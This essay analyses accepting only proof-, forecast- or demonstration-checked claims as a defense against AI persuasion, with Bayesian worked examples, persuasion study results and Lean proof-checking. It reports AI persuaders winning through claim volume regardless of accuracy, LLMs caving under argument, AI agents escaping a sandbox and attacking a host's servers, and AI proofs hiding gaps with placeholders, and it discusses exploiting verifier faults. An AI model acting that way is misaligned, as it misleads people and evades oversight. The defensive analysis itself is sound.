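# Accepting only claims that can be checked by proof, forecast or demonstration, as a defense against persuasion

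## Why a mind might accept only checkable claims

People get most of their beliefs from other people and rarely check what they hear. They judge a claim by how good the argument sounds and by their opinion of the speaker, which works tolerably well when speaker and listener are about equally clever. A persuader is a party that wants to change a belief whether or not the new belief is true. Judging claims this way works badly when a persuader argues much better than the listener.

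One possible defense against persuasion is a gate, a rule fixed in advance that lets a claim change one's beliefs only if it passes a stated check. The check could be a proof that a computer can verify, a record of past forecasts, or a demonstration that others can repeat. A claim that doesn't pass leaves beliefs unchanged, however well it is argued. This rule would be extreme for most of daily life. The case for it starts from the idea that an argument is weaker evidence when the person making it is very good at arguing.

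### When a convincing argument is no evidence

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described the problem in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013, reposted 2019). When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, a writer of pseudohistory, and found him obviously right. Then he found the rebuttals obviously right, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on. He escaped this cycle by reading other cranks. Some were nearly as gifted as Velikovsky, and their theories contradicted one another, so at least some had to be wrong even though all of them seemed practically proven. Alexander concluded that his sense of being convinced was worthless in ancient history, and he took the professors' word instead. If someone now gives him a good argument for a different account of the Early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes sense but won't change his mind.

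He calls this the correct Bayesian response, and the arithmetic bears him out. Bayes' rule, written with odds, gives:

*odds after the argument = odds before × (chance of a convincing argument if the claim is true ÷ chance of one if it is false)*

Suppose a listener gives a claim a 10 percent chance of being true, and an ordinary speaker can make a convincing case for 80 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones. A convincing case is then four times as likely if the claim is true, so hearing one should raise the listener's estimate to about 31 percent. If a more skilled speaker can make a convincing case for 99 percent of true claims and 96 percent of false ones, that ratio falls to 1.03 and the estimate should stay at about 10 percent, even though the argument feels at least as strong. These numbers are made up, but the direction holds quite generally, because true claims were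 already fairly easy to argue for and extra skill mostly helps in arguing for false ones.

Something similar may happen to the cues people use to judge a speaker. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, points out that a person usually needs years of study to speak fluently on a hard subject, and that helping patiently takes effort. A language model does both easily and has no visible stake in the outcome, so its fluency and patience don't carry the information they would in a human speaker. Maynard presents this as a hypothesis with predictions to test, and it should be treated as one.

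One defense against manipulation is to learn to spot it, or to have software spot it. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), argued in an online exchange with Wei Dai that recognizing a message as manipulative takes about as much sophistication as producing it. His clearest example is an attacker who generates many messages and picks the one most likely to mislead the target. An equally able defender would predict the same effect, and could block the message or attach a warning.

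Christiano meant this as reassurance, and it is some reassurance for a listener whose own AI system matches the attacker's. For everyone else it is a reason to worry, since a listener who is far behind at producing manipulation will be about as far behind at recognizing it. Dai also worried that an attack might look like a normal conversation about philosophy or about what one ought to do, where even a listener with equally capable software may have no reliable way to find the false step.

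Alexander refuses arguments only in fields where he knows little and knows that bad arguments sound good. He also praises responsible doctors, who ignore exciting new studies until many further studies and meta-analyses have come in. Unlike his response to Velikovsky, the doctors' habit lets enough evidence change their minds about a new treatment, and eloquence can't speed this up. Their habit is therefore a rough version of accepting only checkable claims.

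### How persuasive AI systems are now

The main evidence is *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 listeners. In the first three, listeners rated their agreement with one of ten British policy stances from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Software randomly assigned each listener a human or AI persuader, and nobody told the listener which. The researchers compared each shift in agreement with that of a control group, which had chatted with ChatGPT about something unpolitical. The AI persuaders were leading models of late 2025 and early 2026, instructed to rely on information.

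| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The researchers let them choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered prizes of up to £1,000. For coaching, 43 of them came back to practice against the AI that had beaten them and to see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching made no statistically detectable difference to how persuasive they were. In the fourth experiment, listeners could give part of a £1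 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI system raised the average gift by about 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

For a rule that accepts only checkable claims, the source of the AI's persuasive lead matters more than its size. AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, and the number of fact-checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

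Listeners hardly noticed whether claims were accurate. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with the listener's feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also associated with about equal changes of mind. These results come close to the condition under which Alexander's refusal is the right policy.

A shift of about 13 points on a 100-point scale is large for one short chat, but it is not superhuman persuasion in the sense of being able to talk anyone into anything, and most of it faded. Among the listeners whom the researchers reached again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The listeners were paid volunteers reading text from strangers. When the AI wrote at the same speed and length as the best humans, it only tied with them, which suggests that its advantage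 came more from the volume of text than from arguments nobody could answer.

The British experiments also gave listeners no warning and no rule to follow, so they do not measure how well a guarded person would resist persuasion. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay on how persuasive AI might affect society, sets a much harder test for "highly competent persuasion" than those listeners faced. The person is told beforehand that the AI may be lying and can fake its sources, and can talk with it for as long as they like. The AI passes if there is about an even chance that the person then trusts it above other sources of information for the next few days.

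Others doubt that the laboratory results hold outside the laboratory. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organization Forethought, sorts persuaders into four tiers: the median human, the median professional, the best humans alive, and the superhuman. Linch puts current AI systems somewhere between the first two because the effects visible outside experiments are so small. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for those effects in the American midterm elections and found very little. One campaign used chatbots to canvass voters by text message, and only 1.7 percent of those it targeted replied. Republicans paid for about 90 percent of the AI-generated advertising, yet Democrats did better in key races than the polls had predicted. This is weak evidence about the advertising, since many other things affect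 an election.

Tadepalli explains the gap by saying that people in experiments have already agreed to listen. This seems right, and it gives people less reason to fear a bot that texts strangers. It is less reassuring for people who consult an AI system every day, because they have also agreed to listen. Still, nobody has clearly encountered a persuader that would justify such a strict rule, so for now the rule is a precaution.

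### Claim, certificate, verifier

The gate gets around Christiano's difficulty by asking the listener to check evidence instead of recognizing manipulation. Recognizing manipulation may take a mind as capable as the manipulator's, but some kinds of evidence are far easier to check than to produce. For example, it may take people a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 89 and 97 do, without knowing who found them or why.

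Under the rule, the persuader states a claim and attaches a certificate, which is anything that lets somebody check the claim. A verifier, which may be a program, a person or an institution, examines the certificate and either accepts or rejects it. If the verifier accepts it, the claim may change the listener's beliefs. If the verifier rejects it, those beliefs stay the same. In either case, the listener gives no weight to the talk that came with the claim.

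Every step of a formal proof is exact enough for a program to check. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tax computation. The AI system returns a figure with a proof that it follows from the taxpayer's signed documents under the published rules, and an independent checker examines the proof before anyone acts on the figure. The proof does not establish that the documents are genuine or that the tax rules were translated correctly into formal language. Avni and colleagues leave both problems, along with free-form prose, outside their scheme.

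A forecasting record works differently, because it shows how reliable a source is and supports the source's claims only through that reliability. If it rained on about 70 percent of the days to which a weather forecaster gave a 70 percent chance of rain, and her other percentages matched the results equally well over a few hundred days, then even a listener who knows no meteorology has reason to give her figure for tomorrow some weight.

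A claim backed by a repeatable demonstration comes with a procedure for checking it. If a stranger says that red cabbage juice turns pink in vinegar, anyone with a cabbage and some vinegar can test this the same day, and the stranger's persuasiveness won't affect the result.

The quality of a gate depends on its soundness and coverage. A verifier is sound if it never, or almost never, accepts a false claim. Coverage is the share of true and important claims that can have a certificate the verifier accepts. Suppose the verifier would accept one false claim in 10,000, and only 5 percent of true claims can get a certificate. The fraction in the formula above is then 500, so a claim with a 10 percent chance of being true rises to about 98 percent if it is accepted. If it arrives without an acceptable certificate, it falls only to about 9.5 percent. Rejection is therefore very little evidence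 that a claim is false. Low coverage does little to weaken confidence in the claims that pass, but it keeps out many true ones.

If a check accepts one in 10,000 false claims, a persuader who can try out 100,000 of them in private would find about ten that pass, and would submit only those. Soundness therefore has to hold against the worst claim that a capable opponent can find, not just on average.

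High soundness is easy to get if coverage does not matter. *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a dialogue on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes an extreme case. Alice keeps tightening the restrictions on a dangerous AI until it can only supply proofs of theorems that people have chosen in advance. (Zermelo-Fraenkel is the standard set of axioms for mathematics.) A verifier reads each proof, outputs a single 0 or 1, and is then destroyed with thermite. Bob, who has objected to every earlier version, agrees that this one might work but says it is now useless. In his field, most of the work is thinking up the right theorems, and people seldom know in advance which one they need. Letting the AI propose the theorems would make the device far more useful, but it would also give the AI a wide channel for influence again.

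### Believing a claim and acting on it

A gate as defined so far controls what a mind believes, which only partly determines what it does. Alexander mentions several arguments that he has never heard anyone refute and that nobody he knows fully lives by. One is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify handing over one's wallet. Someone who can't refute an argument may still not believe its conclusion, or may believe it and not act on it.

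People also act on claims they do not believe. They leave the building when the fire alarm goes off, even if they think it is probably a drill. A persuader who cannot get a claim accepted can still ask the listener to act on it just in case. Accepting only checkable claims does not protect against this unless the listener also limits what he will do on the basis of claims that have not passed a check. Conversely, he can accept a claim and still have no reason to act on it, since a proof that a bridge will carry forty tonnes is not by itself a reason to build the bridge.

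*Risks from AI persuasion* separates beliefs that guide what people do from beliefs that they merely profess, and suggests that professed beliefs are easier to change and matter less. Some of the change measured on the 100-point scale may be only in professed beliefs. The donations are better evidence of a change in beliefs that guide action, because listeners gave up real money, though never more than a pound. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect an effect on giving.

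The value of accepting only checkable claims depends on which claims can be checked and whether persuaders will target the checker. Theorems and tax returns can be checked, but it is much less clear what checkable evidence could accompany the claim that a business partner is honest or that a war is unjust. A persuader who gains nothing by eloquence has good reason to work on the checker instead, and the faults that came to light in 2026 in proof assistants, the programs that check formal proofs, make this a practical worry. A persuader can also mislead with a selection of claims that are all true.

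## How the rule works and what it costs to refuse a claim

The rule excludes some arguments that would have taught the listener something. How much she loses by ignoring them depends mainly on who is arguing.

Suppose she gives a claim a 30 percent chance of being true, and honest speakers convince her of 80 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones. If everyone she hears is honest, a convincing argument should raise her estimate to 0.63:

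*(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 0.63*

Now suppose half of all arguments come from a persuader who convinces her 95 percent of the time, whether the claim is true or false, and she can't tell his arguments from the honest ones. She will then find the argument convincing for 87.5 percent of true claims and 57.5 percent of false ones, so being convinced should raise her estimate only to about 0.39.

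To put a price on this, let her either bet £1 at even odds that the claim is true or not bet at all.

| | All speakers honest | Half of arguments from the persuader |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate after a convincing argument | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Estimate after an unconvincing argument | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Average result per claim if she bets whenever convinced | gains 10p | loses 14p |
| Average result per claim if she ignores arguments | 0 | 0 |

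A gate that shuts out these arguments costs her 10p per claim when the speakers are honest. When the persuader is around, it saves her 14p per claim if she would otherwise have bet whenever she felt convinced. Betting that way loses money on average once the persuader supplies more than about 21 percent of the arguments. The gate also discards failed arguments, which are strong evidence against a claim with or without the persuader. The losses also depend on the kind of belief, since a mathematician can get certificates for far more of what matters to her work than a juror can.

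But a listener who knew that half the arguments came from the persuader wouldn't need a gate, because she would see that 0.39 is less than one half and keep her money. In this example, the gate helps only a listener who misjudges how many of the arguments are the persuader's, or who knows but is persuaded anyway.

### When free evidence does harm

This is an instance of a general result. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a rational person never expects to do worse by hearing free evidence before she makes a decision. The proof, as Ahmed and Salow explain in *Don’t Look Now*, compares two quantities:

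*value of deciding now = max over acts a of [ Σ P(e) × EU(a given e) ]*

*value of listening first = Σ P(e) × [ max over acts a of EU(a given e) ]*

Here *e* stands for each thing she might hear, *P(e)* is her probability of hearing it, and *EU* is the expected payoff of an act. If she decides now, she has to choose one act for every case. If she listens first, she can choose the best act for each case, and she can still choose the same act every time, so her expected payoff can't be lower than if she decides now.

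Ahmed and Salow apply this to a bettor who can hear a free tip on a horse. She only needs some opinion of how reliable the tipster is. That opinion can be low, because she can ignore a tip she thinks worthless. If the theorem's assumptions held for a listener facing a persuader, the listener could never expect to gain by refusing claims she can't check.

The assumption that she knows how reliable the speaker is looks doubtful here. She can always average over her uncertainty, as a strict Bayesian would reply, but the theorem guarantees a gain only by her own probabilities, which may be wrong. If she thinks 10 percent of the arguments come from the persuader when half do, she will expect to gain about 5p per claim by listening but will lose 14p.

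She may also have no single probability to offer. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that Good's theorem fails for people with imprecise beliefs, at least under the plausible existing theories of how such people should decide. To see how, suppose the listener in the example above has no idea what share of the arguments is the persuader's, so it could be anything from none to all. At 0.3 she would bet against the claim, expecting to gain 40p. After a convincing argument, her estimate could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.63. If she judges bets by their worst case, she will then turn this one down, and she can foresee this before she listens. In the worst case, all the arguments are the persuader's and he will convince her 95 percent of the time, so she expects only 2p if she listens first and does better to bet without listening.

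Good's theorem also assumes that hearing the evidence does no harm in itself. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography who can first read a plot summary that names the villain. The summary is free and accurate, but reading it spoils the novel. Schwarz also points out that the proof assumes the person's later self will update correctly and choose well. A persuader may design a message to prevent this, by wearing the listener down or frightening her. The listeners in the British experiments hardly noticed which claims were inaccurate, so it would be hard to trust them to update correctly.

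Ahmed and Salow argue that even a perfect reasoner can sometimes do better by not looking at the evidence. In their example, she glances at an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions, and she can read it only to within one position on either side. If the hand is at 53, she can narrow it down to 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so she thinks the number is probably even. The glance misleads her in the same way at every position. If someone then offers her two 60-cent tickets, one that pays a dollar if the number is odd and one that pays a dollar if it is even, she will always buy the wrong one. She can't correct for this because she can't tell exactly which evidence she has received. One can object that she would give more weight to the middle position, which would make the glance helpful again, and philosophers still dispute the case.

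Uncertainty about the evidence doesn't cause this trouble by itself. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended Good's result to people who update on evidence they aren't certain of.

According to the traditional view, which Wheeler describes as Bayesian lore in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, apparent exceptions to Good's principle involve a hidden cost of learning. Much of the trouble with a persuader fits this description, because listening to him can do harm. A gate makes sense when the likely harm is greater than the value of what the listener would learn. It can also help because she may have no idea how often a brilliant speaker could convince her of something false, but a fair idea of how often a particular checking program accepts something false. The argument for adopting a gate has no certificate of its own, so she would have to accept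 it before the gate is in place.

### Trying until something passes

A known error rate is only useful if the persuader can't wear it down by repetition. If a verifier wrongly accepts a fraction *ε* of false certificates, and the persuader makes *n* independent tries, the chance that at least one gets through is:

*1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ*

With an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one error is about 0.10 over 1,000 tries and 0.63 over 10,000. Over 100,000 tries, an error is practically certain.

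In the first section's example, where 5 percent of true claims could get a certificate, acceptance by a verifier with this error rate raised the probability that a claim was true from 10 percent to about 98 percent. If the persuader makes 10,000 tries at every claim he wants to push, the verifier will accept 63 percent of his false claims. It will also accept about 65 percent of his true ones, if bad certificates for true claims slip through at the same rate. Acceptance is then only 1.03 times as likely for a true claim as for a false one, the same ratio as for the skilled speaker who could argue for almost anything, so it barely moves the estimate from 10 percent.

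Wojtowicz, an economist at Harvard, has similarly proved that, in his model of persuasion, persuasive messages are hard to find but easy to adopt once someone else supplies them. Finding one is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. This suggests that much of persuasion is search, which gives an advantage to a persuader with a lot of computing power. A gate doesn't remove this advantage, because the persuader can search for whatever passes the check instead of whatever convinces a person.

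The listener can lower the error rate, though she would need a rate of about one in a million to keep the chance of any false acceptance below 1 percent over 10,000 tries. She can also require two verifiers to agree, which would cut the chance over 10,000 tries to about 0.01 percent if their errors were independent. If the verifiers share a fault, a false claim that exploits it will get past both. A third option is to charge for each try. In his exchange with Wei Dai, Christiano expected that people who wanted him to read their messages would often have to put down a deposit or accept legal liability for harm. If a persuader lost a £10 deposit for every certificate the verifier rejected, getting one false certificate accepted would cost him about £100,000 on average.

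Charging for attempts doesn't help if he can make his failed ones in private, on his own copy of the verifier. The calculation also assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of success. But a program that checks proofs gives the same answer every time it checks the same proof. He will never succeed if the program has no relevant fault, but once he finds one, he may be able to exploit it as often as he likes.

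### Where the gate stands and what happens to the rest

The listener has to decide whether to read the argument for a claim. If she chooses not to, software removes the argument and shows her only the claim and the verifier's result. Otherwise, she reads everything but agrees to change her mind only if the certificate passes. Reading everything is more pleasant and loses less information, since an argument may explain why a claim matters or suggest a better way to test it. But it works only if she can read a good argument without being swayed by it.

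An experiment on language models gives some reason to doubt that telling a model to resist persuasion is enough. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, asked six models 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general facts, medicine and hate speech, then argued for the wrong answer for up to four turns. They measured resistance as the share of questions on which the arguments did not turn a right answer into a wrong one. On a sample of questions where the arguments had worked at least once, they also told the models to "maintain correct answers even when presented with persuasive arguments". Resistance rose from 60 to 95 percent for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13 to 39 percent for Llama 3.3-70B and from 39 to 42 percent for Qwen 2.5-7B. The instruction was much vaguer than a rule to accept only checkable claims, and none of these models was among the most capable even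 when the paper came out. Still, most of the models often gave way after being told not to.

When the persuader is strong, these results favor applying the rule before a person is exposed to the persuader's argument. Even then, the wording of the claim needs some care, because a persuader can put much of his case into it. A 40-page certificate in English can also persuade like any other argument if a person has to read it.

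That raises the question of who or what should read the messages. *Risks from AI persuasion* mentions machine-learning systems that people could use to separate manipulative from informative content. Christiano imagined automated systems that would look at most messages first and report their intended effect. Unlike a proof checker, such a system can handle ordinary prose, but a persuader can target a language model as well as a person. Dai guessed that such a filter might compare a message with what an uncorrupted version of the sender would naturally say. People who changed their minds in an unexpected direction would then look manipulated, and moral progress would depend on the filters' predictions. Christiano answered that he would judge a message's likely effects instead of modeling its sender.

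A narrow program is safer because a persuader has less to exploit. It can confirm a proof or compare forecasts with the results, and charm won't change its answer. However, it can check relatively few claims. A reasonable compromise is to let a more capable assistant search for claims and help put them into checkable form, but accept only those that pass the narrow program's check.

Most claims will arrive without an acceptable certificate, and the listener can discard them, hold them or discount them. Discarding is simplest, but it can waste evidence, since a missing certificate can count against a claim. Suppose 95 percent of true claims of some kind could easily get a certificate, and the persuader offers one without it. A listener who had given the claim a probability of 0.3 should lower that to about 0.02. A missing certificate is much weaker evidence where hardly any true claims could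 get one.

Holding a claim means keeping it on a list, where it has no effect on the listener's beliefs until it can be checked by proof, forecast or demonstration. Holding is better than discarding for claims that somebody may be able to check later, such as a prediction about next year's harvest. But the list will grow quickly, and a persuader can choose what goes on it. The listener also has to avoid acting on held claims just in case they are true.

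Discounting seems the most reasonable option, because the listener gives each unchecked argument a little weight instead of none. But small weights add up. If each argument raises the odds of a claim by only 10%, 20 of them will raise an estimate of 0.3 to about 0.74. A persuader who writes quickly can supply 20 arguments in an afternoon, and the volume of claims predicted persuasion very closely in the British experiments. A listener who discounts should therefore cap the total effect of all arguments from one source, and count sources that may secretly be the same as one.

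She also needs a way to withdraw claims she has accepted. A forecaster's record may get worse, other people may fail to repeat a demonstration, or someone may find a fault in the verifier. If she has kept each certificate, with a note of which verifier accepted it and which later conclusions relied on it, she can run the old certificates through a corrected verifier and withdraw whatever no longer passes. Without these records, she will have to doubt all her conclusions or none of them.

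A persuader can exploit this as well. If he can't get a false claim accepted, he may try to get true ones withdrawn by arguing that the verifier is unreliable. That claim should meet the same standard as any other. Someone who has found a real fault in a proof checker can often demonstrate it, for example with a file that anyone can run and that makes the checker accept a proof that 0 equals 1. Until the listener sees such a demonstration, she should treat doubts about the checker as unchecked argument, however eloquent they are.

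### Shelter and vigilance

A listener could also protect herself by withdrawing from the argument for a while. Christiano has proposed separating deliberation (working out what one wants and settling disagreements) from competition (things like making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars). AI systems that did what their owners intended could compete for them and keep them safe while the owners took as long as they liked to think. Once the owners knew what they wanted, they could tell the AI systems how to use whatever the systems had gained.

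Christiano admits that persuasion doesn't fit neatly on either side. People need to hear from others to think well, but the same conversations give them chances to manipulate one another. Two groups could think separately, perhaps for a very long time, but when they met again, each would have reason to suspect that the other had turned hostile. Isolation also removes a check on bad thinking. A community that reasons terribly would normally lose ground to people with more accurate views, but in isolation it might never find out that it was wrong.

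Dai guessed that bad deliberation could easily destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that the loss would be about 10 percent from failures that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10 percent from ones that are harder to avoid.

The rule could make isolation less dangerous, because a sheltered community could still receive proofs and repeatable demonstrations from outside and learn, for example, that its bridges were badly designed. It would help much less in deciding what the community ought to want. Christiano suggested that people might tell their AI systems not to treat untrusted material as evidence about what is good, and to rely on carefully chosen material for moral progress. This would filter moral claims too, but someone would still have to do the hard work of choosing the material.

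The more common alternative is to stay in the conversation and judge each message as it comes. Huang and colleagues tested whether keeping track of confidence helps with this by asking their six models for a confidence score from 0 to 5 with each answer. Average resistance fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and question set. GPT-4o-mini lost about 19 percentage points on average, and Qwen 2.5-7B's resistance to the basic arguments fell from 61 percent to 5 percent on the hate-speech questions. Llama 3.2-3B and Mistral 7B did better with the scores, perhaps because they had resisted so little at first. Confidence tended to fall turn by turn before an answer changed, so the scores may be more useful as a warning to an outside observer than as a defense.

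Huang and colleagues note that in psychological research, stating one's confidence tends to strengthen resistance, so the same result may not hold for people. When they also trained the models on examples of the models' own failures, GPT-4o-mini resisted in nearly 99 percent of cases, while Llama 3.3-70B stayed at about 14 percent. With results this uneven, the defense is hard to rely on without testing it on the particular person or model it is supposed to protect.

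Vigilance works better with outside evidence. In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) proposes that AI agents fact-check what they read online. The agent would pick out the claims worth checking, look for evidence, examine the source, decide what to believe and explain the decision to its user. He tested part of this with 60 invented cases, in which an agent had to decide whether to include a misleading document in a summary. The 19 models he tried included between 62 and 98 percent of the documents. When they were also given a sentence refuting the document and a warning about its source, most included fewer than 10 percent, and the worst included 32 percent.

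These are large improvements, but Schlichtkrull supplied the refutations and warnings himself, so the test measures whether a model uses a good refutation, not whether it would have found one. He reports that the best automated fact-checkers get only 60 to 65 percent of real claims right, and that attackers can plant false evidence where the checkers will look. With an error rate so far above 1 in 10,000, a persuader would not need many tries to get a false claim accepted.

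Schlichtkrull also says that an agent needs a fixed policy for cases where it finds no evidence either way. An agent that believes only what it can confirm behaves much like a gate, while one that believes whatever it can't refute is open to any lie too new for anyone to have investigated. This choice matters for fake charities. Without the added refutations and warnings, the models in his test relayed almost every fraudulent appeal. People give most in the days just after a disaster, before good evidence about a new charity is available. A gate would stop the fraudulent appeals in those days, but also honest ones from new charities that hadn't yet had time to prove themselves.

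## What a machine-checked proof establishes

A proof assistant checks each step of a proof written as code. A proof that passes is the strongest evidence a listener can require, but it establishes only that a formal statement follows from certain assumptions. The listener still has to work out what the statement means and whether the assumptions hold.

### One theorem from start to finish

Lean is the proof assistant in which AI systems have recently written many of their proofs, and a short theorem is enough to show how it works. The theorem concerns any operation that combines two things into one, as addition does. Suppose that combining a thing with itself always gives the same result as combining any two things whatever. Then all combinations give the same result. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025), in *The Equational Theories Project*, mention this as an easy example of a kind of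 question that they settled more than 22 million times. In Lean, the theorem and its proof could look like this:

```
theorem all_results_equal {M : Type} (f : M → M → M)
    (h : ∀ x y z, f x x = f y z) :
    ∀ x y z w, f x y = f z w := by
  intro x y z w
  exact (h x x y).symm.trans (h x z w)
```

The symbol ∀ means "for all", and `f x y` is the result of combining x with y. Everything before `:=` is the statement that, given a collection M, an operation f and the property h, `f x y` always equals `f z w`.

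The two lines after `by` are the proof script. The first picks four arbitrary members of the collection, and the second uses the assumption twice. Applying the assumption to x, x and y gives `f x x = f x y`, which `.symm` reverses to `f x y = f x x`. Applying it to x, z and w gives `f x x = f z w`. Then `.trans` joins the two equations to give `f x y = f z w`.

Lean runs the script to build a proof term, an expression that contains every step:

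```
fun x y z w => Eq.trans (Eq.symm (h x x y)) (h x z w)
```

Here the script contains nearly all of the term. Longer scripts often call search procedures that try many possibilities, and only the successful one appears in the term.

The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, then works out what the term proves and accepts it only if this matches the theorem's statement. It applies a fixed rule to each piece of the term. For example, `Eq.trans` can join two equations only if the first ends with the expression that the second begins with. If someone wrote `h x y x` instead of `h x x y`, the term would prove `f y x = f z w`, and Lean would reject the proof even though a tired reader might miss the difference.

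The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a proof relies on, and for this theorem the list is empty. Much of the mathematics in Lean relies on three standard axioms, which let people treat statements that imply each other as equal, treat equivalent objects as equal, and pick a member from any nonempty collection. In *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation*, Miller (2026) directed an AI system to formalize a result about large numbers of moving particles, and required every main theorem to rely on exactly these three axioms.

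Someone who receives a proof should check this list, because a file can compile with a gap in it. The word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and Lean only gives a warning. An author can also declare the difficult step a new axiom. Both appear on the list. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites an audit that rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs, all by one AI model on one set of problems, because they relied on a placeholder like `sorry`.

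### Finding a proof and checking it

The listener has to trust the kernel but not whoever wrote the proof. The kernel applies the same rules whether the proof came from a mathematician, a language model or the persuader himself.

Finding a proof is much harder than checking one because the searcher has to choose each step. If a proof takes 50 steps and each step has ten plausible choices, a blind search has 10⁵⁰ possible sequences to consider, while the kernel has to check only 50 steps.

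Bolan and colleagues used this difference to run a large project whose contributors didn't have to vouch for one another. They took 4,694 simple laws about operations and asked whether each one implied each of the others, which makes 22,028,942 questions. Volunteers and automated provers sent in answers, and Lean checked them all. The hardest question took several months, and its proof is just over 4,000 lines of code.

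Checking a proof can be slow. *Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025) describes a 2016 result whose certificate takes up about 200 terabytes and takes two days to recheck on a computing cluster. (Interactive proofs, in which the verifier questions the prover instead of reading the whole proof, can sometimes shorten this work.) Even so, the computer only has to follow instructions, so a listener with enough computing time needs no mathematical talent.

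The listener may also learn very little about why the theorem is true. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Its AI agents found the proof in 88 hours and took another 17 to formalize and check it. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) notes that the Lean version has 616,000 lines and that, as far as anyone had publicly said by then, no human had read the accompanying 166 pages in full. Gamburd objects that such a certificate shows that the steps are valid but not the reasons for taking them. The missing explanation is a loss to mathematics. It matters less to a listener who only wants to avoid false beliefs, although understanding the reasons would help her judge related claims that have no certificate.

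### Claims that something exists and claims that nothing does

One example is enough to prove some claims, such as the claim that an operation can give the same result in either order and still depend on how its inputs are grouped. Averaging is such an operation. The average of two numbers doesn't depend on their order, but averaging 0 and 4 and then averaging the result with 8 gives 5, while averaging 4 and 8 first and then averaging 0 with the result gives 3.

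Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, use this difference to explain why AI systems can certify mathematical results more easily than the safety of software. Let *R(a, w)* be any test that a computer can always finish. For instance, *a* might be a program, and *w* an input together with a number of steps after which it makes the program misbehave. There are then two claims one might want to establish:

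*∃w R(a, w): some w passes the test*

*∀w ¬R(a, w): no w passes the test*

Logicians call claims of the form "some w passes" Σ₁ and claims of the form "every w passes" or "no w passes" Π₁. The claim that a program has a flaw is Σ₁, because one working exploit settles it. The claim that a statement has a proof is also Σ₁, because one proof settles it. The claim that a program has no flaws is Π₁, and establishing it requires an argument that covers every input and every number of steps.

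A finite proof can cover infinitely many cases by using an invariant, which is a property that holds at the start and survives every step. Suppose a program sets a counter to 0 and adds 2 forever, and someone claims the counter will never show 7. Watching it for a year wouldn't prove this. But 0 is even, adding 2 to an even number gives an even number, and 7 is odd. These three facts take seconds to check and prove the claim for every step. Kang and Kim point out that verified software relies on the same kind of argument, with far more complicated invariants.

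Persuaders often try to win trust for a product by saying that experts have attacked it for years without finding a flaw. Kang and Kim would not count this as assurance, because in their usage a claim without a proof has none. That seems too strict for ordinary belief. A million random tests without a failure are good evidence that random inputs rarely cause one. They are much weaker evidence that an attacker will fail, because an attacker picks the inputs most likely to work. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents combined several previously unknown flaws to escape from a sandbox (an isolated test environment) that OpenAI had tested and validated. About 700 of the agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

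Kang and Kim prove that, in general, an AI system cannot close this gap by searching so well that its failure to find a flaw proves there is none, however clever the system is. In their setup, a proposer suggests candidates for each problem, up to some limit, and an exact checker tests them. The system answers "yes" if any candidate passes and "no" if all of them fail. Every "yes" is correct, but if no program can correctly decide for every problem whether a passing candidate exists, then infinitely many of the "no" answers are wrong.

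No program can sort all mathematical statements into provable and unprovable ones, by an argument that goes back to Alan Turing in 1936. Under mild conditions, the same holds for sorting programs into safe and unsafe ones. If only finitely many "no" answers were wrong, someone could list those problems in a table and change their answers to "yes". The corrected program would then sort every problem correctly, which is impossible, so infinitely many "no" answers must be wrong. The argument requires only that the proposer be a computer program that always returns a candidate, so it applies equally to blind guessing and to a model trained on every proof ever written.

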